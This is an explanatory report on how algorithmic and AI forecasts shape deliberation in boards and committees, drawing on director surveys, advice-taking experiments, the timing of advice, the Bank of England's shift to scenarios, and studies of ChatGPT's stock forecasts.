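# How algorithmic forecasts affect deliberation and judgement in boards and other decision-making bodies

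## What an algorithmic forecast is and how it reaches a board

An algorithmic forecast is a prediction that a statistical model, a machine-learning system or a language model computes from data. It can be a probability (a 70% chance that a borrower repays), a quantity (the price of a house in six months), a score or a ranking. Lenders, courts, universities and employers apply these forecasts to individual cases. Boards of directors, committees and management teams increasingly have access to them for larger decisions, such as whether to buy a company or close a branch network.

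Boards and other decision-making bodies deliberate, which means that members exchange information and reasons before they decide. A forecast can help by adding information that no member has. It can also do harm if members stop sharing what they know because the question already seems settled. Adopting the forecast in place of one's own judgement is called deference, and whether deference helps or harms a board depends on more than the forecast's accuracy.

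### Prediction and judgement

A board deciding whether to buy a smaller competitor for £200 million, for example, needs to predict how likely the two businesses are to combine successfully. It also needs to judge what success and failure would each be worth to the company.

Suppose a model trained on past acquisitions estimates a 70% chance of success. The directors estimate that a successful acquisition would be worth £300 million and a failed one £80 million. The expected value is then 0.7 × 300 + 0.3 × 80 = £234 million, which is £34 million more than the £200 million price. They can also calculate the chance of success at which the deal would break even. Solving 300p + 80(1 − p) = 200 gives p = 54.5%, so the 70% forecast is well above break-even.

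Suppose a company with heavy debts receives the same forecast. A failed deal would breach the terms of its loans and force it to sell a healthy division, an outcome its directors value at minus £60 million. The expected value falls to 0.7 × 300 − 0.3 × 60 = £192 million, £8 million below the price, and the probability of success needed to justify the price rises to 72.2%. The two boards have identical predictions but ought to reach opposite decisions. Improving the model would not remove this difference, which comes from how much each company would lose if the deal failed. Some of what a board must weigh, such as the closure of a plant in a town that depends on it, has no obvious price, and including it in the calculation requires judgement.

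In *Ownership and Trust*, the legal scholar Langenbucher (2025) describes AI in this supporting role as a "prediction machine" and gives the example of a bank deciding how many branches to close. A system that has learned from customers' reactions to earlier closures can estimate who would move to online banking, and may find unexpected correlations. The board still has to weigh the considerations and make the value judgements. In her account of German and Delaware company law, directors may ask for such support but must "own" the decision, so they cannot have an AI decide for them.

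Her example also shows where predictions go wrong. A model built on one bank's customers in one region may fit those customers very well but generalise badly to others. Any such model is also slow to reflect new technology and changed preferences, because it relies on correlations in existing data. A board that buys companies has the same problem if its model was trained on deals financed when borrowing was cheap.

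In practice, a tool's output can easily mix prediction with judgement. A tool that returns "proceed" or an amber warning light has compared a probability with a threshold that somebody chose. A designer also has to choose which errors count most when the model is trained. Directors who receive only the recommendation therefore adopt someone else's view of how serious failure would be. They can make that judgement themselves only by asking for the probability and the threshold separately.

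### Three routes into the room

An algorithmic forecast is least visible when it reaches the board through management's papers. For example, a finance team runs a model, and the board reads that an acquisition should save £40 million a year. The directors may never learn that software produced the figure, or that management picked it from several. Deloitte's *Board use of AI* (2026), a survey run with the Society for Corporate Governance, drew comments suggesting that some of what companies report as board use of AI is use by the management and governance staff who prepare the board's materials.

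Directors can also query a tool themselves. *Bots in the boardroom* (Birchall, 2026) describes a chief executive who has an AI play an activist investor, and a director at an acquisitive company who asks one to argue against every deal. A director using a tool this way chooses the question and can ask again, which is not possible with a figure printed in a board paper. But only that director sees the answer, and the others may not know that their colleague is drawing on it in the meeting.

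Lloyds Banking Group's "board bot" mostly follows this route. In April 2026 the bank became the first company in the FTSE 100, the index of the largest companies on the London stock exchange, to acknowledge using an AI agent to support its board. The bank's corporate governance director told Retail Banker International that Lloyds was "trialling" AI tools to prepare for discussions by speeding up analysis and broadening the range of perspectives. Board Intelligence, a software and advisory firm, supplies the tool, which the bank was using mainly before meetings at the time.

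Finally, an AI system could take part in the meeting itself. Pippa Begg, the chief executive of Board Intelligence, told Retail Banker International that at a later stage the software might interrupt directors to warn them that they were falling into a trap, or to disagree with them. She called giving it a formal vote a "dangerous leap", although Kazakhstan's sovereign wealth fund has given an AI system one. An executive whose firm administers about 30,000 board meetings a year told Birchall that some boards have reportedly used AI to break a stalemate, which is usually the chair's job.

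### How many boards use AI

Several firms asked directors about AI use in 2026, and the results differ widely. PwC, an accounting and consulting firm, surveyed about 600 directors of US public companies for its *2026 Annual Corporate Directors Survey* (2026), published in September. It had released one result a month earlier in *Board oversight of AI transformation* (2026). Two sellers of board software published much higher figures in June, Diligent in *Board AI use rises* (Nolen, 2026) and OnBoard in its *2026 Board Effectiveness Survey* (2026). Board Intelligence, the supplier to Lloyds, asked about discussion instead of use. *Board decision-making under pressure as AI forces leaders into higher-stakes choices* (Pantelides, 2026) reports the result.

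| Survey | Who answered | What they reported | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| PwC | About 600 directors of US public companies | They use AI in their oversight role | 40% |
| Nolen | 104 directors of US public companies | They used generative AI in board work in the past six months | 82% |
| OnBoard | 531 directors, executives and governance staff | They used AI for board work in the past six months | 92% of the directors |
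| Deloitte | Company secretaries, lawyers and other governance staff at public companies (73 answers) | They did not know whether directors had used AI for meetings in the past six months | 71% |
| Pantelides | 405 directors, chief executives and finance chiefs in the UK, US, Nordics and Middle East | Their board had discussed which decisions should stay human-led | 84% |

Some of the gap between 40% and 92% comes from the wording of the questions. A director who tried ChatGPT once in the spring has "used AI in the past six months" but might hesitate to say that she uses it in her oversight role. Diligent found that 66% of directors had used AI for board work in 2025: 10% used it regularly, 25% used it sometimes or for certain tasks, and 31% were "dabbling". Without the dabblers, the total is 35%, the same as PwC's figure for that year. The samples differ, so the match may be a coincidence,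 but it suggests that the firms' figures differ mainly because they count different things as AI use.

The Board Intelligence figure needs similar care because it measures how many boards were discussing the use of AI in decisions, not how many were using it. *AI in the Boardroom* (Chandler, 2026) reports that 49% of the respondents' boards were actively discussing which parts of their decision-making to hand to AI, another 34% had discussed the matter without proposing changes, and 15% had left it to management. Chandler describes the 49% as having reached "the implementation stage", while Birchall describes them as reviewing which decisions humans should continue to make.

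All of these firms sell software, advice or audits to boards, so they benefit commercially from a finding that boards are rushing into AI without proper tools or guidance. OnBoard presents a written AI policy as the best predictor of board effectiveness in its data. Among respondents whose boards enforce such a policy, 88% said that effectiveness had improved over the year, against 55% of those whose boards had no policy. But the enforcing group had only 32 respondents, everyone was rating their own board, and OnBoard notes that the boards in this group are more likely to be corporate and large. Better-resourced boards may be more likely both to write policies and to rate themselves highly.

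Surveys like these are a better guide to the trend in use than to its level. When the same firm repeats a question, its bias probably stays roughly constant, and the repeated questions all showed increases: from 35% to 40% at PwC, from 66% to 82% at Diligent and from 69% to 92% at OnBoard. This is good evidence that use is growing, but it does not show that nine directors in ten consult algorithmic forecasts, because most of the reported use is clerical. The directors in OnBoard's survey who used AI most often used it to summarise documents (54%) and to write or tidy minutes (53%). In Deloitte's survey, only 8% of 61 respondents knew of a board that had used AI for scenario analysis or stress testing. All these surveys largely miss the forecasts inside management's papers, because directors cannot report forecasts they do not know about.

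Some directors worry about relying too heavily on AI output. In a PwC survey, 35% of 561 directors chose overreliance that weakens human judgement as one of up to three AI risks that most concerned them. Only 8% of the public companies that answered Deloitte's question on policy had told directors to review AI outputs or check their accuracy.

### How people weigh a forecast

Psychologists measure how far a forecast moves someone by a quantity called weight on advice. A person gives a first estimate, sees the advice, and then gives a final estimate:

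weight on advice = (final − first) / (advice − first)

Suppose a director first expects the acquisition to add £100 million to annual sales. The forecast is £140 million, and she revises her estimate to £130 million. Her weight on advice is (130 − 100) / (140 − 100) = 30/40 = 0.75, which means she moved three quarters of the way from her first estimate to the forecast. A weight of 0 would mean she ignored the forecast, and a weight of 1 would mean she adopted it.

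Logg, Minson and Moore (2019) report in *Algorithm appreciation* that people usually move only 30–35% of the way towards advice. When the advice comes from one randomly chosen person, they would generally be more accurate if they averaged it equally with their own estimate (a weight of 0.5). A good forecast should get more weight than that. If the director's errors and the forecast's errors are independent and neither estimate is consistently too high or too low, the best weight for the forecast is the variance of her errors divided by the sum of the two variances. With a typical error (standard deviation) of 20 for her and 10 for the forecast, the best weight is 400 / (400 + 100) = 0.8, so her 0.75 would be close to ideal. With the typical errors reversed, the best weight would be 0.2 and 0.75 would be a serious mistake, so the measure alone can't show whether she moved the right amount.

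Algorithm aversion is the tendency to discount an algorithm, typically after seeing it err, even when it is more accurate than the alternative. The best-known evidence comes from experiments that Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey published in 2015. Participants who had watched an algorithm make mistakes became less willing to choose it over a human forecaster, though it was more accurate on average, and they forgave their own mistakes more readily. Participants in the control groups, who had not seen the algorithm err, chose it more often than they chose themselves or another person. The experiments therefore do not show a general distrust of algorithms, although later writers often cite them as proof of one, as Logg and colleagues point out.

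Logg and colleagues found the opposite tendency, algorithm appreciation: people gave more weight to the same advice when they believed it came from an algorithm. In one of their six experiments, 202 participants guessed a man's weight from a photograph, saw an estimate of 163 pounds, and guessed again. Half read that the estimate was the average of other people's guesses, and the other half read that an algorithm had computed it from such guesses. The average weight on advice was 0.30 in the first group and 0.45 in the second. The effect weakened when participants chose between the algorithm's estimate and their own. Professionals who make forecasts regularly relied on the algorithm less than lay people did, which made their estimates less accurate.

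*Humans rely more on algorithms than social influence* (Bogert, Schecter and Watson, 2021) reports both tendencies. Across three experiments, 1,500 participants estimated the number of people in photographs, with advice attributed either to an algorithm or to the average guess of 5,000 people. They relied more on the algorithm, especially when the pictures were harder. In the third experiment, the researchers made half of the advice 100% too high. The weight participants gave to advice then fell by about 0.11 when it was attributed to the crowd and by more than 0.14 when the same error was attributed to the algorithm.

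How much of this applies to boards is uncertain. The participants worked alone, mostly had no special expertise, and answered questions with checkable answers. Directors have experience and a reputation to protect, which might make them resemble the professionals who gave the algorithm too little weight. But strategic questions are also hard, and people relied on the algorithm most when questions were hard.

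Automation bias is the tendency to follow a system's output without checking it, even when contrary evidence is at hand. It is different from placing a high weight on advice. Suppose the director has a letter saying that the target's largest customer is leaving. If she adopts the forecast of £140 million without asking whether the model accounted for the loss, she shows automation bias. If she asks, learns that it did, and then adopts the forecast, her weight on advice is the same, but she has made the check her role requires. The European Union's AI Act mentions automation bias in its provisions on human oversight.

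Anchoring is the tendency of later estimates to move towards a number seen first. It does not require trust in the source, and a seller's asking price can anchor a buyer who knows it is inflated. If the director sees the £140 million in a board paper before she has thought about sales, she may estimate £135 million and regard that as her own view. Nobody can then calculate her weight on advice, because she never made a first estimate. Directors usually see the figures in management's papers before making their own estimates.

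### Five directors and one forecast

These tendencies matter more in a group because a group's strength lies in its members' separate opinions, as a small calculation shows. Five directors must judge whether an acquisition will earn back its price within five years. Each director is right 65% of the time, and a forecast is right 75% of the time. All errors are independent, so a mistake by one director does not make a mistake by another director or the forecast more likely.

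If the directors vote and ignore the forecast, the majority is right whenever three, four or five of them are right:

- exactly three right: 10 × 0.65³ × 0.35² = 0.3364
- exactly four right: 5 × 0.65⁴ × 0.35 = 0.3124
- all five right: 0.65⁵ = 0.1160

(The 10 and the 5 are the numbers of ways to pick the three or four directors who are right.) The total is 0.7648, so the board is right 76.5% of the time when it votes, even though each director is ten percentage points less accurate than the forecast. If all five defer to the forecast instead, the board is right 75% of the time.

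They can do better still if they judge first and follow the forecast only when they split 3–2. This split occurs when exactly three are right (0.3364) or exactly two are (10 × 0.65² × 0.35³ = 0.1811), so it happens on 0.5176 of all questions. The forecast is right on 75% of these, which adds 0.3882. On the other questions the directors follow their own majority, which adds 0.3124 + 0.1160 = 0.4284. In total they are right on 0.8166 of questions, or 81.7%.

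The gain comes from using the forecast where the directors' vote carries the least information:

| Directors' vote | How often it occurs | How often the majority is then right |
|---|---|---|
| 5–0 | 12.1% | 95.7% |
| 4–1 | 36.1% | 86.5% |
| 3–2 | 51.8% | 65.0% |

In a 3–2 vote, two votes on each side cancel out, so the result is no better evidence than one director's judgement. A forecast that is right 75% of the time is better evidence than that, but it does not justify overturning a 4–1 vote.

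The rule changes if the forecast is much better. A forecast with 90% accuracy is more reliable than even a 4–1 majority. A board that followed it on every split vote and kept its own view only when unanimous would be right 90.7% of the time, compared with 90% if it always followed the forecast and 89.4% if it used the forecast only for 3–2 splits. Once the forecast's accuracy passes 95.7%, even a unanimous board should defer to it, because the directors' votes no longer improve accuracy on this kind of question.

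Correlated errors do more damage. Directors who have all read the same management paper may all make the same mistake. Suppose the five directors share a single view on 40% of questions, that view is right 65% of the time, and they judge independently on the rest. Following the forecast on 3–2 splits then gives an accuracy of 0.4 × 0.65 + 0.6 × 0.8166 = 0.75, the same as always following the forecast. With any more overlap, always following it is better. If the directors always agree, the board never uses the forecast because there are no splits. It is then right 65% of the time, and its unanimous votes give no sign of the errors.

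The forecast may also be wrong on the same questions as the directors. Some questions are hard for everybody, and directors tend to split on those. A forecast could be right 75% of the time overall but only 60% of the time on split votes. A board that followed it on split votes would then be right 73.9% of the time overall, less often than if it had ignored the forecast. For a board that wants help with close calls, the useful figure is the forecast's accuracy on those calls. Shared tools could add to the overlap in errors. ChatGPT (58%) and Microsoft's Copilot (53%) were the most widely used in OnBoard's survey, and directors who put the same question to the same model before a meeting may all arrive with the same opinion.

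Real boards differ from the calculation in other ways. They make few acquisitions, so nobody knows whether a director is right 65% of the time or 55%. They also talk before they vote, so the director who has the letter about the departing customer can change the other four directors' minds if she mentions it. A count of independent votes leaves out this effect. Deferring to the forecast removes the benefits of both independent votes and discussion. If three of the five directors adopt the forecast before the vote, the majority always matches it and the board is right 75% of the time, whatever the other two think. For that reason, some experiments vary whether a group sees the forecast before or after its members have formed their own views.

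## Showing the forecast before or after discussion

*Timing of Algorithmic Advice*, a working paper from the business school INSEAD, reports two laboratory experiments in which teams made predictions with help from an algorithm. In the first, the researchers varied whether teams received the algorithm's advice and whether it came early or late in their work. Teams that received the advice early made better decisions than those that received it late, because they adopted it more readily.

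Teams that received the advice early also put less effort into making sense of the problem together and working out how the predictors related to the outcomes. If the task were to forecast sales at new shops, for example, a team that already had a forecast could finish without noticing that shops near a railway station do well on weekdays, or asking whether the next site is near one.

The second experiment repeated the first and also varied the algorithm's quality. When the algorithm was poor, early advice lowered the teams' performance. Teams that saw the advice early relied on it more than teams that saw it late, and they had done less of the reasoning that might have exposed its mistakes.

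Early advice therefore had an advantage only when the algorithm was good enough to follow. A lender that scores thousands of loans can check its model against repayments within a year or two. A board that makes one large acquisition every three years has no such record, so it can't easily tell whether its algorithm is more like the good one or the poor one.

The working paper argues for late advice because, in the longer term, a team can draw on the understanding it has built. Blaettchen and Sinchaisri describe a similar tension in *Designing Algorithmic Advice for Learning in Sequential Decision Making*. Tools that make a task easy can improve short-term results, but people then get less of the practice they need for when the tool is missing or wrong, or when they have to oversee it.

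### Physicians and television viewers

In an experiment reported in *Designing AI-Based Work Processes*, Yin and colleagues (2025) asked physicians to diagnose cases while thinking aloud. One group saw an AI system's advice only after giving an initial diagnosis, another saw it together with the clinical information, and a control group had no AI advice. Physicians who gave a diagnosis before seeing the advice were the most accurate and the best calibrated (their confidence most closely matched their accuracy), and the control group did worst on both measures.

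Physicians who had to reach their own diagnosis first went through the clinical information more thoroughly and engaged more actively with the AI's reasoning. They were better at telling correct advice from incorrect, and they gained more from good advice that contradicted their initial diagnosis. They remained open to correction, even though committing to an answer early could have led them to defend it.

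Late advice had much less influence on participants in *Improving Human Deception Detection Using Algorithmic Feedback* (Serra-Garcia and Gneezy, 2025), an experiment that used videos from the British television game show *Golden Balls*. In the show's last round, two contestants talk and then secretly choose to "split" or "steal" a prize that averages more than £13,000. If both split, they share it. If only one steals, that contestant takes everything, and if both steal, neither gets anything. Contestants nearly always promise to split, but 46% steal.

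Participants who watched the conversations without help correctly guessed whether a contestant would split or steal only 53.5% of the time, while a machine-learning model using contestants' facial expressions, speech, age and other details was right 65.6% of the time. In the main experiment, 597 participants watched 20 videos each. For two of the three groups, the researchers flagged four videos in which the model predicted that the contestant was very likely to steal or very likely to split. One group saw each flag before the video and the other saw it afterwards. Three of the four flags were correct, but the researchers did not tell participants how accurate the model was.

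| When participants saw the flag | Average predicted chance of stealing, videos flagged "split" | Average predicted chance of stealing, videos flagged "steal" | Correct guesses, both kinds of video |
|---|---|---|---|
| Never (same videos, no flags) | 37.4% | 43.7% | 51.7% |
| After the video | 36.3% | 52.5% | 54.8% |
| Before the video | 26.7% | 64.7% | 63.8% |

The last column averages the accuracy figures for the two kinds of flag, because each participant in the flag groups saw two of each kind. Anyone who followed every flag would have been right 75% of the time, so even the participants who saw the flags first used them too little. Those who saw them afterwards were barely more accurate than those who had no flags.

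Participants who saw the flag late became more confident in themselves and came to believe that they were at least as accurate as the algorithm, though their opinion of the algorithm did not fall. Serra-Garcia and Gneezy suggest confirmation bias as the cause: people who see a flag before forming a view look for evidence that supports it, while people who already have a view compare the flag with that view and discount the flag. The same habit would make an early forecast harmful when it is wrong, because a board would look for evidence to support it.

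Serra-Garcia and Gneezy also sorted 13 earlier studies by the timing of the advice. The advice affected what people did in all nine studies where they saw it before forming a judgement, but had little or no effect in the four where they saw it afterwards. In one of the nine, 79% of participants agreed with an expert system's incorrect legal opinion. The studies covered tasks as different as choosing an insurance plan and sentencing offenders, so something other than timing may explain part of the pattern. Late advice can also influence people considerably, as it did in the weight-guessing experiment by Logg and colleagues, whose participants had already made a guess.

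The physicians were better equipped than the viewers to evaluate late advice. They had the training to check a suggested diagnosis against the patient's symptoms, and they could examine the AI's reasoning. The viewers were little better than chance at the task and the flags came without reasons, so they had few ways to tell the wrong flag from the three correct ones. The viewers also recorded no answer until they had seen the flag, although the researchers had asked them to think about their guess while they watched.

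The five-director example shows how much this ability to tell good advice from bad matters. A director there is right 65% of the time and the forecast 75%, so she would be right 75% of the time if she always followed it. If she judges first, she will sometimes keep her own answer when the forecast contradicts it. That helps her when she is right and the forecast is wrong, which happens on 0.25 × 0.65 = 16.25% of questions, but hurts her when she is wrong and the forecast is right, which happens on 0.75 × 0.35 = 26.25%.

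To do better than 75%, she must therefore reject wrong forecasts at more than 26.25 / 16.25 = 1.6 times the rate at which she rejects correct ones. If she rejects 60% of the wrong forecasts that contradict her and 20% of the correct ones, her accuracy is 0.75 + 0.6 × 0.1625 − 0.2 × 0.2625 = 79.5%. If she rejects half of each, her accuracy falls to 70%. Judging first helped the physicians because it made them more selective, whereas the viewers mostly gave the flags less weight.

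Directors probably fall between the two groups. Like physicians, they know their field, but they rarely learn whether a strategic judgement was right, and a figure in a board paper may come with no more explanation than a flag on a video. If directors were given the forecast's main inputs and reasons, they could check it against what they know, which would make a forecast shown after discussion more useful.

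### Supplying facts and supplying an answer

In *It depends on the timing* (Yan and Gurkan, 2023), teams did better when a chatbot helped them early. In the experiment, 47 teams of four met by video and ranked five new energy drinks by likely profit. Each member received only 14 of the 25 pieces of information, so a team could find the correct ranking only by pooling what its members knew. Psychologists call this a hidden-profile task, and groups usually do badly at it because members spend their time on information that everyone already has.

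Members read their own information for 10 minutes and then had 15 minutes to discuss it. The chatbot posted three important facts, two minutes apart, beginning at the start of the discussion for some teams and halfway through for the others. The researchers scored each ranking out of 12 by how close it was to the correct one. Teams with the early chatbot averaged 8.24, and teams with the late one averaged 6.54.

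This chatbot increased the exchange of reasons and information, whereas early advice in the INSEAD experiments reduced it. *Chatbot Catalysts* (Gurkan and Yan, 2023) reanalysed the same teams' conversations. Two raters scored how fully each team used its information, giving an item one point if a member only mentioned it and five if a member combined it with another item. Teams with the early chatbot averaged 59.2 points, compared with 47.7 for teams with the late one. The difference arose in the first half of the discussion. Members of the early-chatbot teams also rated their teammates' information as more valuable.

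These findings need not conflict with the INSEAD results, because the chatbot supplied facts and the INSEAD algorithm supplied an answer. A team can adopt a predicted figure without further discussion, but a team told that one drink faces a legal problem still has to weigh that fact against production costs and the other four products. One or two members already knew each fact the chatbot posted, so posting it brought private knowledge into the discussion. The researchers think this also encouraged members to share other information.

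Time may explain part of the result. The late chatbot posted its last fact after eleven and a half minutes, which left the team three and a half minutes to use it, compared with eleven minutes for the early teams. The experiment also had no group without a chatbot and none in which a person supplied the same facts, so it can't show that the help had to come from a chatbot. Researchers operated the chatbot behind the scenes and had chosen its three facts in advance because they mattered to the decision. The sample was also small. Yan and Gurkan report an F statistic of 38.06 for the difference in scores, which is far too large for the averages and spread they give. Their second paper gives 4.99 (p = 0.03), which fits the data much better but is only moderately strong evidence.

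The best time to give a group advice about how to work together may differ from the best time to show it a forecast. Colin Fisher of the UCL School of Management found that groups shared more critical information when an adviser interrupted them during a task than when they heard the same advice beforehand, according to Workplace Insight's *Interruptions may actually improve team decision making, claims study* (2017). AI systems that facilitate discussion give this kind of advice.

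A board can get background facts before it sees the forecast. Directors could receive the target's accounts, customer contracts and debts a week before the meeting and see the predicted savings later. But someone still has to choose those facts, and a management team that wants the deal can influence the board through that choice even if it holds back the forecast.

### The Bank of England's move towards scenarios

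The Bank of England's Monetary Policy Committee is an example of a standing committee that changed the forecast it worked with. Its nine members vote on Bank Rate, the interest rate the Bank uses to keep inflation close to 2%. For most of its history, the committee built its quarterly report around one central forecast of inflation and growth. That forecast shows what the Bank would expect if interest rates and energy prices followed the paths implied by financial markets.

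In Taylor (2026), *Central reservations*, a member of the committee describes the problems this caused. The forecast was supposed to represent the committee's collective judgement, so it was partly an input to the decision and partly a product of it. When the market path for interest rates produced an inflation forecast too far from target, the committee sometimes added a large judgemental adjustment to signal the policy it thought appropriate. The forecast then already contained some of the members' own views about what to do.

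Each forecast also started from the previous one and added the latest news. According to Taylor, this could let distortions build up unnoticed, and the errors were persistently in one direction between February 2025 and February 2026. This resembles anchoring, although a modelling routine contributed to it.

Ben Bernanke, the former chair of the US Federal Reserve, reviewed the Bank of England's forecasting in 2024. He recommended that the Bank emphasise the central forecast less and add scenarios on topical risks, according to the summary in investingLive's *BoE Gov. Bailey committed to acting on Bernake’s recommendations* (2024). He also wanted the Bank to replace or thoroughly rebuild its main model and to drop its fan charts, which show the range of possible outcomes as widening bands around the forecast. He warned that small quarterly updates could make the Bank slower to recognise larger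 changes in the economy. The governor, Andrew Bailey, committed the Bank to acting on the recommendations.

The Bank has since changed its practice. It included scenarios in its November 2025 report and updated them in February 2026. The Bank of England's February *Monetary Policy Report* (2026) still presented a central projection as a reasonable baseline for most of the committee. The scenarios let members compare how different interest-rate policies might perform if the economy developed differently. Individual members now also publish paragraphs explaining their own views, and Taylor notes that members differ on how likely and how important the scenarios are.

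In April 2026, after the Iran war had made energy prices highly uncertain, the Bank of England published three scenarios instead of a central forecast. It had gone without a central forecast only once before in recent memory, in May 2020, when it published a single illustrative scenario for the pandemic. In Scenario A, the mildest of the three, energy prices follow the path implied by futures markets and household spending is weak. Reuters (2026) reported that inflation in this case would peak at a little over 3.5% at the end of the year and then fall to a little below 2%. Scenario B has a more persistent energy shock. Scenario C has a severe shock and larger "second-round effects", in which firms and workers respond to higher energy costs by raising other prices and wages. According to the Bank's April report, the committee voted 8–1 to keep Bank Rate at 3.75%, and the other member wanted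 4%.

Members soon used the scenarios to explain their positions. In remarks that investingLive (2026) reported in May, Swati Dhingra said that policy looked tight enough to avoid a rise in interest rates if Scenario B came about. Sarah Breeden said that the committee would need to act quickly, and possibly forcefully, if the conflict became prolonged and second-round effects were pronounced. These remarks separate a prediction about the economy from a judgement about the right response. But members made them in public after the vote, so they are weak evidence of how members discussed the decision in private.

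Replacing a single forecast with three scenarios does not remove the forecast's influence. Taylor argues that staff must build every scenario from some central case, so a mistake in that case carries over to all of them. He also cites a warning from Charles Goodhart, a former committee member, that people who see an odd number of scenarios may assume the middle one is the most likely. The three April scenarios varied the energy shock and the second-round effects together, which made it hard to see what each contributed. Taylor's speech added the other six combinations. One of these used the Bank's traditional assumptions and fell between scenarios A and B.

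The Bank of England's July report included a central projection again and said that the risks to inflation were tilted upwards relative to it. The projection's absence from the April report therefore looks like a response to exceptional uncertainty rather than a permanent change, although scenarios and individual paragraphs are part of a longer reform.

No one appears to have published a measurement of how these changes have affected the committee's discussions or votes. The Bank issued its first *Forecast Evaluation Report* in January 2026, but it examined forecast errors. It attributed much of the largest recent error to energy prices and other global factors the Bank could not have known in advance. Even a careful comparison of votes before and after April would be hard to interpret, because the change in presentation coincided with a war and a sharp rise in energy prices.

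### Recording private estimates first

The experiments suggest a procedure in which members record private estimates, see the forecast, and then discuss both. For an acquisition, each director would read the background facts and write down a probability of success, with the main reason for it. The company secretary would collect the answers. The chair would then show the forecast, its main inputs and the spread of the directors' estimates, and start the discussion with the largest differences.

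A director who wrote 30% because a major customer is leaving would then have to explain why her estimate differs from a forecast of 70%, so the rest of the board would hear about the customer. The procedure also gives the board the first vote it needs if it wants to use the forecast only for close calls, as in the example of the five directors. The records would let the board calculate each director's weight on advice and eventually compare the directors' accuracy with the model's.

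Each part of this procedure has some support, but from different settings. The physicians who gave their own diagnosis first worked alone. The INSEAD teams reasoned more when advice came late, but that alone does not show that written private estimates would have the same effect in a boardroom. A board that tried the procedure would also have to keep the forecast out of the papers directors read before the meeting, because a private estimate is of little use if the director has already seen the forecast.

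Senior people may find advice harder to accept when it arrives after they have made a judgement. *The Devil's Advocate*, a research summary from the business school of the Chinese University of Hong Kong, argues that such advice invites a direct comparison and makes any contradiction more obvious. Senior experts may feel threatened by this because their credibility depends on independent judgement. For example, a chair who has just written down an estimate of 80% may not welcome a forecast of 40%. Showing the board the estimates without names could make it easier for her to change her mind.

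The main drawback of showing the forecast late arises when the forecast is reliable. In the *Golden Balls* experiment, showing the flags late instead of early reduced accuracy on the flagged videos by nine percentage points. The better the forecast, the more selective people must be in rejecting it for judging first to help. If the forecast in the earlier calculation were right 90% of the time, the director would have to reject wrong forecasts nearly five times as often as correct ones to be as accurate as if she always followed it. Few people could do that on questions they get right only 65% of the time.

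Time pressure strengthens the case for showing a reliable forecast first. INSEAD Knowledge's *Should AI Nudge You or Tell You What to Do?* compares signals that prompt people to pay attention with signals that recommend an action, and notes that the first kind takes time and effort to use. When speed is critical, a direct recommendation may work better if it is reliable. If a bank's treasury committee has an hour to respond to a funding problem and its model has been accurate on hundreds of similar days, the committee would probably do better to start from the model's figure and spend the hour looking for reasons why today might be different. A board considering an acquisition usually has weeks to decide and a forecast with a much shorter record, so the case for showing the forecast first is weaker.

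## Executives who asked ChatGPT and executives who asked each other

Writing down an estimate before seeing a forecast does not always protect people from bad advice. In *Research*, a Harvard Business Review article, Parra-Moyano, Reinmoeller and Schmedders (2025) describe an experiment in which managers and executives made a private forecast, then either consulted ChatGPT or talked to each other. Those who consulted ChatGPT made less accurate forecasts the second time, while those who talked to each other became more accurate.

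The executives looked at a recent chart of the chipmaker Nvidia's share price and forecast the price one month ahead. The researchers then randomly assigned them either to discuss the share in small teams or to consult ChatGPT, with instructions not to talk to peers. Everyone then forecast the price again. The researchers' article gives the sample as "nearly 300", which is probably more reliable than the "over 300" in a news report, *AI made executives worse at stock picking* (Çelebi, 2025).

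According to Çelebi, the two groups started from similar forecasts. Participants who consulted ChatGPT then raised theirs by an average of $5.11, and those who talked to peers lowered theirs by an average of $2.20. ChatGPT users also became more likely to give a forecast with decimals, such as $137.42, and the discussion group became less likely to do so.

The researchers treated decimals as a sign of overconfidence, since nobody can know a share price to the cent a month ahead. This measure is crude, because a participant who copied a figure from ChatGPT would have copied its decimals too, without necessarily feeling surer of it. Asking for a range would have measured confidence more directly, because people who feel surer give narrower ranges.

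### One share and one month

The researchers assigned people at random, so the $7.31 gap between the two average revisions is good evidence that ChatGPT and peers moved forecasts in opposite directions. The evidence on accuracy is much weaker because it depends on how one stock's price moved in one month.

Suppose both groups' forecasts started at an average of $140. The ChatGPT group would have finished at $145.11 and the discussion group at $137.80. If Nvidia ended the month at $130, the average forecast would be $15.11 too high in the ChatGPT group and $7.80 too high in the discussion group. If it ended at $150, the averages would be $4.89 and $12.20 too low, and the experiment would have seemed to favour ChatGPT. The result therefore depends on one share's price in one month, a problem that testing more shares over more months would solve but adding participants would not.

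Discussion can also improve accuracy through averaging. Suppose three executives forecast $120, $140 and $160, and the price turns out to be $135. Their errors are $15, $5 and $25, which average $15. If they talk and all settle on their average of $140, each is wrong by only $5, even if nobody shared any information about Nvidia. The error of a group's average forecast is never larger than the average of its members' errors. But averaging alone would not have changed the average forecast, so its $2.20 fall suggests that the discussions also made people more cautious.

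Executives either used ChatGPT or talked with peers, so the experiment can't show how they would do with both. The researchers recommend asking an AI for a preliminary assessment and then having a team debate it, but they did not test this. In the INSEAD experiments, teams that received an algorithm's advice early did less reasoning of their own.

### Testing the explanations

Parra-Moyano and colleagues offer five explanations. ChatGPT probably projected Nvidia's past rise into the future, and the version the executives used had no live market data. Its detailed, confident answers impressed many executives, who gave them more weight than their own judgement. Access to the tool may also have made them feel that they knew everything they needed to know. ChatGPT lacks the unease that a person may feel when looking at a steeply rising chart. Executives in the discussion groups heard other views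 and may have moderated extreme forecasts to avoid looking naive.

The experiment did not separate these explanations, but *What Does ChatGPT Make of Historical Stock Returns?* (Chen, Green and colleagues, 2025) tested whether language models extrapolate. The researchers gave GPT-4o, an older OpenAI model, twelve weeks of returns for ten unnamed shares and asked it to predict how they would rank by return the following week. They repeated this for 1,283 sets of shares that people had ranked in an online contest.

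GPT-4o put more than ten times as much weight on the latest week's return as on the previous week's, while the human contestants put about three times as much. The shares' returns tended to reverse from one week to the next, so the shares GPT-4o ranked higher tended to do worse than those it ranked lower.

The contestants also reacted more strongly to losses than to gains. Losses from all twelve weeks significantly affected their rankings, but only the latest week's gain did. GPT-4o gave the most weight to recent gains. This fits the idea that people are warier of a rising price than ChatGPT is, which would matter for a share that had risen as much as Nvidia's.

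In a separate test, Chen and colleagues gave GPT-4o up to ten years of monthly returns for each of about 500 randomly chosen cases. They asked for the next month's expected return and a range that should contain the actual return 80% of the time. The table compares its answers with estimates taken directly from the past returns.

| | Taken from past returns | GPT-4o's forecasts |
|---|---|---|
| Average expected monthly return | 1.38% | 2.0% |
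| Average width of the 80% range | 24.8 percentage points | 21.1 percentage points |
| Actual returns that fell inside the range | 78.0% | 69.3% |

The actual returns averaged 1.12%. GPT-4o's forecasts for the average monthly return over the next ten years had a mean of 4.11%, which compounds to about 62% a year. The past average of 1.38% compounds to about 18%.

### How a model's faults reach the user

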